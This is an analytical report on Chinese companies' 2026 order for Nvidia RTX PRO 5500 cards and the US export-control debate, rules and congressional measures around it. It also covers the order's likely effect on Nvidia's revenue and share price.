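Huang argues that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips and later compete with Nvidia in other countries. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, took the same view in 2025 when he defended sales of the H20. He did not want to give Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it.

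Other officials doubted that Huawei could fill the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His estimate was probably far too low, since Cottier and Bye's figures for Epoch AI imply sales of roughly 725,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. Part of the difference comes from the more than two million processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries before that route closed, so its 2025 sales overstated what Chinese factories could produce.

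Even so, Huawei could not meet demand at home in September 2026. This weakens Sacks's argument as much as Huang's, because a supplier that sells everything it can make loses nothing whether Nvidia stays out of the market or returns. Over the next year or two, the US decision about Nvidia's chips should have little effect on Huawei's sales. Huawei's output depends much more on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment, which Kwon says are the reason Chinese manufacturers have struggled to close the gap with American companies.

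The controls' longer-term effect is less clear. Chip factories are expensive, and SMIC is more likely to build them if it expects Huawei to have customers for years. A ban on Nvidia's chips provides that assurance, but Beijing can also provide it by telling companies to buy Chinese. Beijing has supported the industry with state funds since 2014, and it held back the H200 when Nvidia was ready to deliver it. Chinese manufacturers would therefore probably get a protected market whatever Washington did, though perhaps a smaller one.

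### Keeping developers on Nvidia's software

Lutnick's word "addicted" referred to Nvidia's CUDA platform. A company that has written its software for CUDA has a reason to buy Nvidia's chips again, and an engineer who learned CUDA at university will use it at work. If Chinese developers had to move to Huawei's CANN, they would fix its faults and write the missing tools. Companies in other countries could then use Huawei's chips more easily.

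This claim has the best support of the four. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips and then returned to Nvidia, which illustrates how strong the attachment to Nvidia is. The RTX PRO 5500 order is also consistent with the claim, since Huawei's Ascend 950PR is, on paper, a better chip for the same work.

But it is a poor argument for allowing this particular card. The three companies want it mainly for inference, which is the easiest work to move to other chips, and all three already run some of it on Chinese chips. Developers also don't need data-centre accelerators to keep up their CUDA skills, because an RTX 5080 runs CUDA and Nvidia can sell it in China without a licence. Without those accelerators, they would lose practice with very large clusters, but the RTX PRO 5500 doesn't give them that practice either.

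A policy of keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia also partly undermines itself. Dependence gives Washington power over these companies only if it might one day cut them off, but each cutoff or threat of one gives them more reason to leave CUDA. By late 2026, the rules had been changing for four years, and ByteDance was both stockpiling Nvidia chips and designing its own.

### The case for keeping the limits

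Supporters of the controls argue that the limit should not rise as consumer products improve. The rule is meant to restrict how much computing power China can use for AI and for its military, and a chip with a TPP of 5,000 is at least as useful for those purposes in 2026 as it was in 2023. It is probably more useful, since developers have found ways to train and run better models with the same computation.

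A fixed limit also becomes stricter in relative terms. When BIS adopted its first limits in October 2022, the H100's TPP was 3.3 times 4,800, while the B300's is about 7.5 times that figure. Nvidia calls such a rule outdated, but the rule's supporters want this effect, because the gap between the best American chips and the ones China may buy grows without any new decision.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the argument about total capacity in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take "millions of chips" and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that a country can smuggle tens of thousands of chips but hardly millions, so well-enforced controls could decide whether China would have such AI at the same time as the United States. A year later, in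 *The Adolescence of Technology*, he dismissed the claim that America wins by spreading its technology, comparing chip sales to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American company made the casings. He argued for strict controls again in an open letter in July 2026.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, made a more modest argument in May 2025. He expected Chinese companies to keep producing models close to the best American ones. He expected the chip shortage to affect deployment more, by limiting how many people the companies could serve and how many AI agents they could run. If Heim is right, the RTX PRO 5500's weakness at pretraining matters little, because the card would relieve the shortage in deployment, where the controls had the most effect.

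Chinese developers have said the shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on the V3.2 model in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than its leading rivals because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it. The next month Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could spend heavily on research.

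These people have an interest in blaming a shortage, because it excuses a model that falls behind. Moonshot's warning about slower releases has the same weakness. But their companies' actions are consistent with a real shortage, since they paid several times the normal price for smuggled servers and ordered workstation cards by the million. At the same time, the shortage has made Chinese developers very good at saving computation. DeepSeek's V3, which it trained on chips with reduced capabilities, surprised American competitors at the end of 2024. The controls have slowed Chinese AI, but nobody has measured well by how much.

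In October 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that allowing large sales of the B30A, the Blackwell accelerator Nvidia was developing for China, would remove most of America's lead in new AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of how long Chinese manufacturers would need to match three million H200s supports the same conclusion. If China can't make up the difference itself, the size of the gap would depend on American sales.

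### A limit on each card and none on the total

The controls may also be outdated because they are too loose, which is the opposite of Nvidia's complaint. They limit the speed of each card but not the number of cards, so a company barred from buying one fast chip can buy several slower ones.

At a TPP of just under 4,800 each, three million RTX PRO 5500s have a combined TPP of

3,000,000 × 4,800 = 14.4 billion.

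If the ten approved Chinese companies each bought their reported allowance of 75,000 to 100,000 H200s, the combined TPP of those chips would be between

750,000 × 15,832 ≈ 11.9 billion

and 15.8 billion. One order from three companies thus involves about as much arithmetic as the entire H200 programme. For the H200s, Nvidia needs licences, laboratory tests and information about remote users, and there is a cap on the total. For the RTX PRO 5500 it needs none of this if the card is exempt.

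In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the export controls on computers ineffective. It found that they covered the performance of single machines and did not deal with buyers who linked many weaker ones. BIS now uses the same kind of rule for gaming and workstation cards.

The cards could replace H200s for running small and medium-sized models, which is how many companies use most of their chips, but not for training the largest models, because their links are too slow.

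A limit on the total would fix this, but it would be hard to apply to products that shops sell one at a time. BIS would have to either track gaming cards through thousands of retailers, or exempt small purchases and watch for buyers who split their orders. Lowering the limit on each card would be simpler but would take more cards away from gamers and engineers. The critics have found a real gap in the rules, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 example mostly describes an inconvenience for the company.

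### Who gains from which rule

Nvidia has the most money at stake. In August 2025, Huang said China could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if it could offer "competitive products" there, according to Fortune. At list price, the three companies' order is worth 70 percent of that amount.

Amodei has commercial interests as well. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose supply of chips he wants to restrict, and some of them give away models that Anthropic's customers could use instead. Anthropic also needs a lot of computing power, which might be cheaper if China bought less. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei has been arguing against the wishes of an investor.

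The US government takes 25 percent on H200s that pass through the country. It gets nothing comparable from an exempt card shipped directly from Asia, so it has a financial reason to prefer licensed sales. Think tanks depend on donors, and one supporter of the Institute for Progress is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic.

### What the order says about demand

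In a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Reuters treats the order as evidence that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware despite the US curbs. Huang could cite the order to argue that Chinese buyers prefer his products even in a reduced form, while critics of chip sales could argue that it shows the controls are working, since Chinese chips are not good or plentiful enough.

Both can be right, and the order is weak evidence for either. It would show which chips buyers prefer only if they could have chosen between Nvidia's and Huawei's, and in October 2026 neither was available. Huawei was struggling to supply its customers, and Downing describes both of China's routes to Nvidia's chips, renting abroad and buying permitted cards, as running short. Companies in that position order whatever they might get, and many probably also asked for more cards than they needed.

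The three companies' plans in December to move money to Chinese suppliers are somewhat more informative. The companies apparently saw Chinese chips as an acceptable second choice, at least for part of their work. That fits both the critics' view that Chinese chips fall short and Huang's warning that restrictions send customers to his competitors.

### Who would go without

Cards that Nvidia sells to China might otherwise go to other buyers. American politicians and AI companies have raised this objection to chip sales in general. Nvidia denied it in September 2025, saying that H20 sales had no effect on its ability to supply other products. It can't easily say that about the RTX PRO 5500, because it has told customers that it can't make enough.

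Other buyers of the card's GB202 chip compete most directly for its supply. In a shortage, gamers, film studios and engineering companies would be the first to face higher prices or longer waits.

The effect on American AI companies is less direct. TSMC makes the GB202 and the B300's processors with closely related processes. A wafer holds about 70 GB202s, which together perform 42,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at the export limit. The B300 combines two larger dies, so a wafer yields only about 30, but together they perform 135,000 trillion. If TSMC used the capacity for B300s instead, each wafer would provide more than three times as much computing power, which American companies could buy.

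Nvidia can't simply make that switch, because the B300 also needs HBM and advanced packaging. As long as those are scarcer than wafers, giving up workstation cards would not produce more accelerators. How many accelerators American AI companies lose because of China's cards therefore depends on which part is scarcest, and this changes from quarter to quarter.

Nvidia's reported plans suggest that its sales elsewhere will displace sales to China, rather than the reverse. Reuters' sources expected Rubin to take up much of Nvidia's TSMC capacity, and Rubin is for large data centres, which Nvidia can't sell to in China. Tom's Hardware attributes the tiny first deliveries to limited supply. If these reports are right, Nvidia is supplying Chinese buyers last. If they bought 300,000 cards, they would take a tenth of the maximum output that Reuters reported for 2027.

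However, no rule keeps them there. The certificate that protects American buyers when Nvidia exports H200s does not apply to exempt cards. If workstation cards for China became more profitable than its other products, Nvidia could legally send all three million to China.

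## How Washington responded

No US official or member of Congress seems to have commented publicly on the RTX PRO 5500 order in October 2026. In November and early December the government and Congress acted against Chinese access to Nvidia's faster chips, but they were responding to a spy scandal and older worries about smuggling and rented chips. None of their measures clearly prevents Nvidia from shipping the RTX PRO 5500 to China.

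### October 2026

Three things probably explain the silence. Nvidia treated the card as exempt from licensing, so the administration had no decision to announce. Many members of Congress were campaigning for the elections on 3 November. Nine days after Reuters reported the order, the New York Times published a story about Nvidia's chief executive that drew far more attention.

Congress was already working on its annual defence bill when the order came. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Lawmakers later chose to put new limits on chip exports in this bill.

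### The scandal at Nvidia

The New York Times reported on 29 October that US officials believed Jensen Huang was the target of a Chinese spy plot. Huang admitted to an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Press reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, and said the US government believed she had spied for China. Beijing has denied that she is a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

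The affair matters for export policy mainly because of Megaspeed. The company has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators cite reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and that an earlier Commerce Department investigation changed course after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials. On 11 November, the senators asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on the matter.

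Huang had also been the best-known opponent of the export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favoured limiting chip exports to China and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on the question. He expected recent events to "change a few minds around here" (Morgan, 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*). Johnson was talking about chip exports in general and did not mention workstation cards.

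Lawmakers also criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. This dispute could matter more for the RTX PRO 5500 than most of the bills in Congress. Exporters usually need a licence to send a listed company any product under US export rules, including products that would otherwise be exempt. If the government listed ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent, Nvidia could no longer freely sell that company the card. There is no sign that any of the three was among the companies the administration had refused to list.

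### The inquiries and hearings

Several committees opened inquiries within days. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, began investigating the H200 programme on 12 November. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they call the 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the United States an unconstitutional tax on exports. They also accuse the Commerce Department of approving sales to Chinese companies with military ties, and to some front companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attacked the fees on similar grounds on 3 December, according to *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026).

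Republicans also investigated. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under export law on 19 November to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The public would learn nothing about the RTX PRO 5500 from such records if Nvidia sells it without a licence. For the same reason, neither the inquiry into H200 approvals nor a ruling against the H200 tariff would directly affect the card.

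Huang appeared before Congress twice in December, both times at a committee's request. House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had also asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December. His testimony was moved to 17 December, and the committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not come voluntarily.

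Huang was chief executive again by the time he testified, as Nvidia had reinstated him and returned him to its board on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the vote was unanimous, although the board's chair had said days earlier that it did not intend to bring him back. Huang told the senators that President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The administration was therefore supporting Huang while many Republicans in Congress were investigating him.

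At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China but said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Some senators accused him of lying about the company's chip sales there, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott focused on smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips abroad. He did not list legal sales of slower chips as a concern. But he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and a senator who took that literally could object to three million Blackwell cards.

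### The rule on data centres abroad

The administration's main action was a BIS rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change it.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing, but the idea was older. The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Morrison Foerster writes that companies had generally anticipated parts of it.

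The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS normally writes its own rules. The change may mean the White House no longer wanted to leave the subject to Lutnick's department, though BIS gave no reason. The term "super intelligence" in the title comes from a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" in such documents, and does not refer to a new category of chip.

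#### Who needs a licence

The rule applies to anyone who exports a covered chip to a data centre, ships it there from another foreign country or transfers it within a country. They need a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions.

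The amount becomes significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. With the figures for the two chips that Chinese companies most want, a data centre could provide them with at most

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757 H200s

or

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B300s.

The true number of B300s is lower than 333, because the chip's TPP is higher with 4-bit numbers. Even 333 would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which is very little for training a leading model.

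BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system, so a provider cannot get around the limit by dividing the chips among connected buildings. Splitting them among unconnected sites would be legal but impractical, because Chinese companies' remote capacity of about one million H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 billion and would need more than 1,300 separate data centres.

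The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. A Malaysian company that bought B300s for local customers needs a licence if it later rents 400 of them to ByteDance. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They could presumably keep running their chips but might not be able to buy more.

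BIS will decide on these applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial it applies to chips for data centres that Chinese companies own outside China. It may therefore still allow some rentals, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on how it uses this discretion.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies and online shops, are exempt. ByteDance can therefore keep using foreign data centres to choose videos for TikTok users without counting that work towards the limit. It would need to use a licensed provider to train a large language model there.

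#### The five additional countries

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. The requirement applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions, but they still need a licence to rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

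The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or limit their access to American chips. Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping AI chips to the four Southeast Asian countries by 26 November.

In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. This changed little in practice because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal also ended a planned control on the weights of AI models.

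#### Whether the rule stops the RTX PRO 5500

The rule does not stop shipments of the RTX PRO 5500 to China. It covers processors in entry 3A090, computers in the related entry 4A090, and associated products, software and technology. If the RTX PRO 5500 qualifies for the workstation exemption, it is outside both entries. If it does not qualify, Nvidia already needed a licence to send it to China before November, so the new rule makes no difference to direct shipments.

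As a result, very different rules apply to the two routes to Nvidia's chips. The 5,000 cards in Weimob's planned cluster would have a combined TPP of about 24 million, twice the threshold for renting covered chips to Chinese companies. If the cards are exempt, Weimob needs no US licence to lease out spare capacity. The same exemption would apply to a cluster of these cards in Malaysia.

Reuters had reported by 13 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to tighten limits on renting after the allegations against Huang.

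### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and authorise spending. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to it because it almost always becomes law. They had a particular reason to do so in 2026 because control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

Mollenkamp reports that by mid-November a proposed package of amendments to the Senate version, S 4784, already contained two chip measures. One would require mechanisms to check whether chips had gone to countries of concern, and the other would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to those countries. At the time, lawmakers were promoting four separate bills on chips and chipmaking.

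The three bills that moved forward were the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tim Scott approved their inclusion on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. His was the last approval House and Senate leaders needed. As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

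#### The export ban

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of "Blackwell-class" chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law at the end of December 2026, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. That would cover most or all of the period in which Nvidia could deliver the RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese companies ordered in October.

Whether the bill applies to the RTX PRO 5500 depends on how the final text defines a banned chip. The card has the Blackwell architecture but only a fraction of the B300's speed, and public descriptions of the bill contain no numerical threshold. The table compares some definitions Congress could use, assuming the card's TPP is just under 4,800.

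| Possible definition of a banned chip | Effect on the RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|
| Any chip with Blackwell architecture | Banned |
| A higher TPP than the H200 | Allowed, because its TPP is less than a third of the H200's |
| Any processor in entry 3A090 | Allowed if the workstation exemption applies |
| The data-centre limits in 3A090, without the workstation exemption | Banned, because its TPP and performance density are too high |
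| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more | Allowed by a margin of 2 gigabytes per second |

The ban seems most likely to set a threshold above the H200, which would let Nvidia keep shipping the RTX PRO 5500. Faisal describes the ban as targeting the world's most powerful AI chips and contrasts these with the H200, which would remain available case by case. A ban on the Blackwell architecture would also cover gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars, and it would miss Rubin, Nvidia's faster next generation, unless Congress named that too.

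The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This could affect the H200. The RTX PRO 5500 needs no licence, so the provision would matter for it only if BIS later required one, as it did with the H20.

The AI Overwatch Act also includes provisions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Like the BIS rule, these would affect rented accelerators, not cards that Nvidia ships to China. Writing the limits into law would make them harder for the administration to withdraw.

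#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the location of the advanced AI chips they export, or monitor stocks of them, according to Faisal. Companies could comply through data centre inspections, written statements about where the chips are, or signals sent to the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

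The signal method works because data cannot travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since ordinary network delays can also cause it.

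The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm his account. But on 30 November it announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for large customers.

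This bill would not stop legal sales of the RTX PRO 5500 to China. It is meant to find chips diverted from their approved destination, and Nvidia would be sending these cards to China openly. The version lawmakers introduced in May 2025 applied to products in 3A090, 4A090 and some related entries, so an exempt card would not need tracking. Senator Warren described a broader goal, saying "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". If the final text were that broad, Nvidia might have to add tracking to the card, which could delay deliveries.

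#### Chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act would restrict how ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell and service machines that make advanced chips, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the servicing provision from a complete ban to a requirement that companies such as ASML get US permission to maintain restricted machines in China.

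The act would not directly affect the RTX PRO 5500, because TSMC makes the card's chip in Taiwan. But it would probably increase Chinese demand for the card. SMIC already struggles to make enough chips for Huawei, and poorly maintained machines would make the shortage worse.

#### Prospects

The bill looked likely to pass in early December, since leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the chip measures. President Trump was harder to predict. In 2025 Nvidia had persuaded Congress, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Banks also leads the effort for the AI Overwatch Act, which Huang apparently now supports.

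Vetoing the defence bill to protect Nvidia's sales would be drastic because it would also block the rest of the bill. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode him within ten days. The bipartisan support for chip limits in 2026 suggests that Congress could do so again. A more realistic risk for supporters of the limits is that the final text will include a weak definition or a broad waiver.

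### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the BIS rule by warning of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access to advanced computing (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The warning came two days before a meeting with Xi Jinping, China's leader (Ferreira, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, 2026). Beijing may have hoped to get the rule delayed or weakened at the meeting.

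It did not succeed. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, and Chinese companies were still changing their budgets because of it in early December. Beijing does not appear to have taken any countermeasure by then.

The threat was credible because China had responded forcefully to an earlier US export rule. In autumn 2025, soon after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of October.

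Beijing could also retaliate against Nvidia, through its antitrust investigation or by blocking imports of the RTX PRO 5500. Blocking imports would be an odd response to the rule, because Chinese companies need the card more when they can rent fewer chips abroad. Weimob announced its planned purchase a week after the leaders' meeting, so it apparently did not expect Beijing to block the cards.

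## What the order meant for Nvidia and the markets

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion worth of cards, but Nvidia will probably earn only a fraction of that. Even the full amount would be less than a third of the company's quarterly revenue.

### Revenue from the cards

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $1.27 billion a day. The table gives the value of six possible deliveries at the reported price of $11,400 a card.

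| Cards delivered | Revenue | Share of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue | Equivalent days of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (about 1 percent of Chinese orders) | $0.7 billion | 0.6% | Half a day |
| 150,000 (5 percent of the three companies' order) | $1.7 billion | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| 300,000 (10 percent of their order) | $3.4 billion | 3% | 2.7 |
| 1 million | $11.4 billion | 10% | 9 |
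| 3 million (their whole order) | $34.2 billion | 30% | 27 |
| 6 million (all Chinese orders reported in October) | $68.4 billion | 59% | 54 |

The supply reports suggest that the three companies will receive between 150,000 and one million cards by the end of 2027. At $11,400 per card, those sales would bring in $1.7 billion to $11.4 billion. Nvidia may get somewhat less, because that price may include the margins of server makers and distributors.

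Nvidia expects to sell far more of its other products. In November it raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028, from 70 percent to 75 percent, according to 财联社's Chinese translation of the earnings call. Revenue for the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 is about $342 billion, including the forecast for the final quarter. Growth of 75 percent on those three quarters alone would bring in almost $600 billion, so the three companies' cards would make up at most about 2 percent of fiscal 2028 revenue. The extra five percentage points are worth at least $17 billion, more than the cards are likely to bring in.

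The orders that Nvidia can't fill are not simply lost revenue, since it can use much of the same factory capacity for more expensive products. A wafer has room for about 70 of the GB202 chips in the RTX PRO 5500, which makes

70 × $11,400 ≈ $800,000

worth of cards if every chip works. The same wafer yields about 30 B300s. If each brings in an eighth of the roughly $600,000 that an eight-chip server costs on the international market, the total is about $2.25 million. This overstates the B300's advantage, because the price includes the rest of the server and the chip needs costly HBM and packaging, but the gap is wide enough to explain Nvidia's priorities.

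Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre platform, brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments. The company would have to sell about 1.75 million RTX PRO 5500s to earn as much.

According to 财联社, Nvidia told investors in November that it charges all customers the same prices and allocates chips mainly by whether a customer has its buildings and financing ready. If it treats the RTX PRO 5500 the same way, it won't raise the price even with twice as many orders as cards, so the orders it can't fill will bring no extra revenue, though resellers may charge more.

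### The November results and the forecast for China

Nvidia published its results on 17 November, four weeks after Reuters reported the order. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, a reprint of the press release, gives a revenue forecast of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, for the following quarter. The forecast assumes no "Data Center compute revenue from China". Its margin of error is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia would earn from 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s.

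Nvidia may expect sales in China even when it leaves the country out of a forecast. It left China out in August, although it had just shipped its first H200s there, as Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China that quarter.

Those sales helped Nvidia beat expectations. Analysts had forecast revenue of $109.11 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Beats Wall Street With $115.8B Revenue* (2026), so Nvidia beat their forecast by $6.7 billion. If the analysts had followed Nvidia's August guidance and expected nothing from China, Hopper sales there account for more than a third of the difference.

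The November forecast is more pessimistic because this time the shipments had ended. Kress said Nvidia's later guidance also excludes them, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

The RTX PRO 5500 could replace some of this revenue. Nvidia would have to deliver about 210,000 of the cards to Chinese customers each quarter to bring in $2.4 billion. At the highest supply estimate for China, 500,000 cards a quarter, they would bring in more than twice the Hopper revenue. But if Nvidia delivers only 5 to 10 percent of the six million cards in 2027, it will average 75,000 to 150,000 a quarter, short of the 210,000 needed.

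It is unclear whether the forecast excludes the RTX PRO 5500 as well. Nvidia divides its revenue into Data Center and Edge Computing, and in August it listed PC and workstation products under Edge Computing. The card is a workstation product by name, so its sales may belong there, in which case the wording about data-centre revenue would not cover them. The question matters little for the current quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027, because Nvidia planned only samples for December, leaving at most a month of commercial deliveries.

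Sales of the cards would be easiest to see in Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue, which was $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, less than a thirteenth of Data Center revenue. Deliveries of 500,000 cards a quarter would add $5.7 billion, or 70 percent, to Edge Computing revenue. Even 75,000 cards a quarter would add about 10 percent.

Nvidia could instead report sales to internet companies as Data Center revenue, because the cards will run in data centers. That might weaken its case that the card is exempt from licensing. BIS could cite the accounting category as evidence of how Nvidia markets the card, though it wouldn't settle the question.

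Nvidia would also take a financial risk by making very large numbers of the cards for China. Much of its $5.5 billion charge for the H20 in 2025 was for chips and materials that it could no longer use. It could sell unwanted RTX PRO 5500s in other countries, so it would probably lose less on each card. But Nvidia would have difficulty finding other buyers for millions of workstation cards at $11,400, so it has reason to be cautious even when orders exceed production.

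### Nvidia's share price

The order should have had little effect on Nvidia's shares. In the latest quarter, the company kept about 56 percent of its revenue as net profit, or $2.70 per share. If it earned the same margin on the RTX PRO 5500, the three companies' whole order would bring a one-time profit of about $19 billion, or 80 cents per share. If Nvidia delivered only 5 to 10 percent of the order, the profit would be 4 to 8 cents per share.

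Investors might reasonably value the news at more than that, because the order suggests that Nvidia could sell export-compliant cards in China for years. But Nvidia could not promise delivery, and either government could still stop the sales.

The change in Nvidia's share price on 20 October is weak evidence of how investors weighed these points. The Reuters story appeared on BNN Bloomberg's website at 1:45 p.m. New York time, a little over two hours before the market closed, so most of that day's trading had probably taken place before investors knew about the order. Comparing the change with the wider market would remove the effect of news that moved all shares, but not that of other news about Nvidia or AI.

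Market moves in early November are even harder to link to the order. Bloomberg's report that Nvidia would deliver only about 1 percent of the Chinese orders came within a day or so of the US elections on 3 November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Investors were also considering the New York Times's 29 October report on Jensen Huang. 财联社 describes worries that the election result would lead to policies reducing demand for AI computing. These events affected Nvidia's whole business, while Bloomberg's report concerned about $700 million of near-term sales.

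The largest reported move came later. Nvidia's shares fell about 13 percent after the November results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary whose figure deserves some caution. Revenue had beaten expectations, but investors had plenty of bad news to consider:

- Huang had resigned five days earlier.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, was investigating the company's accounting, according to AiSeek.
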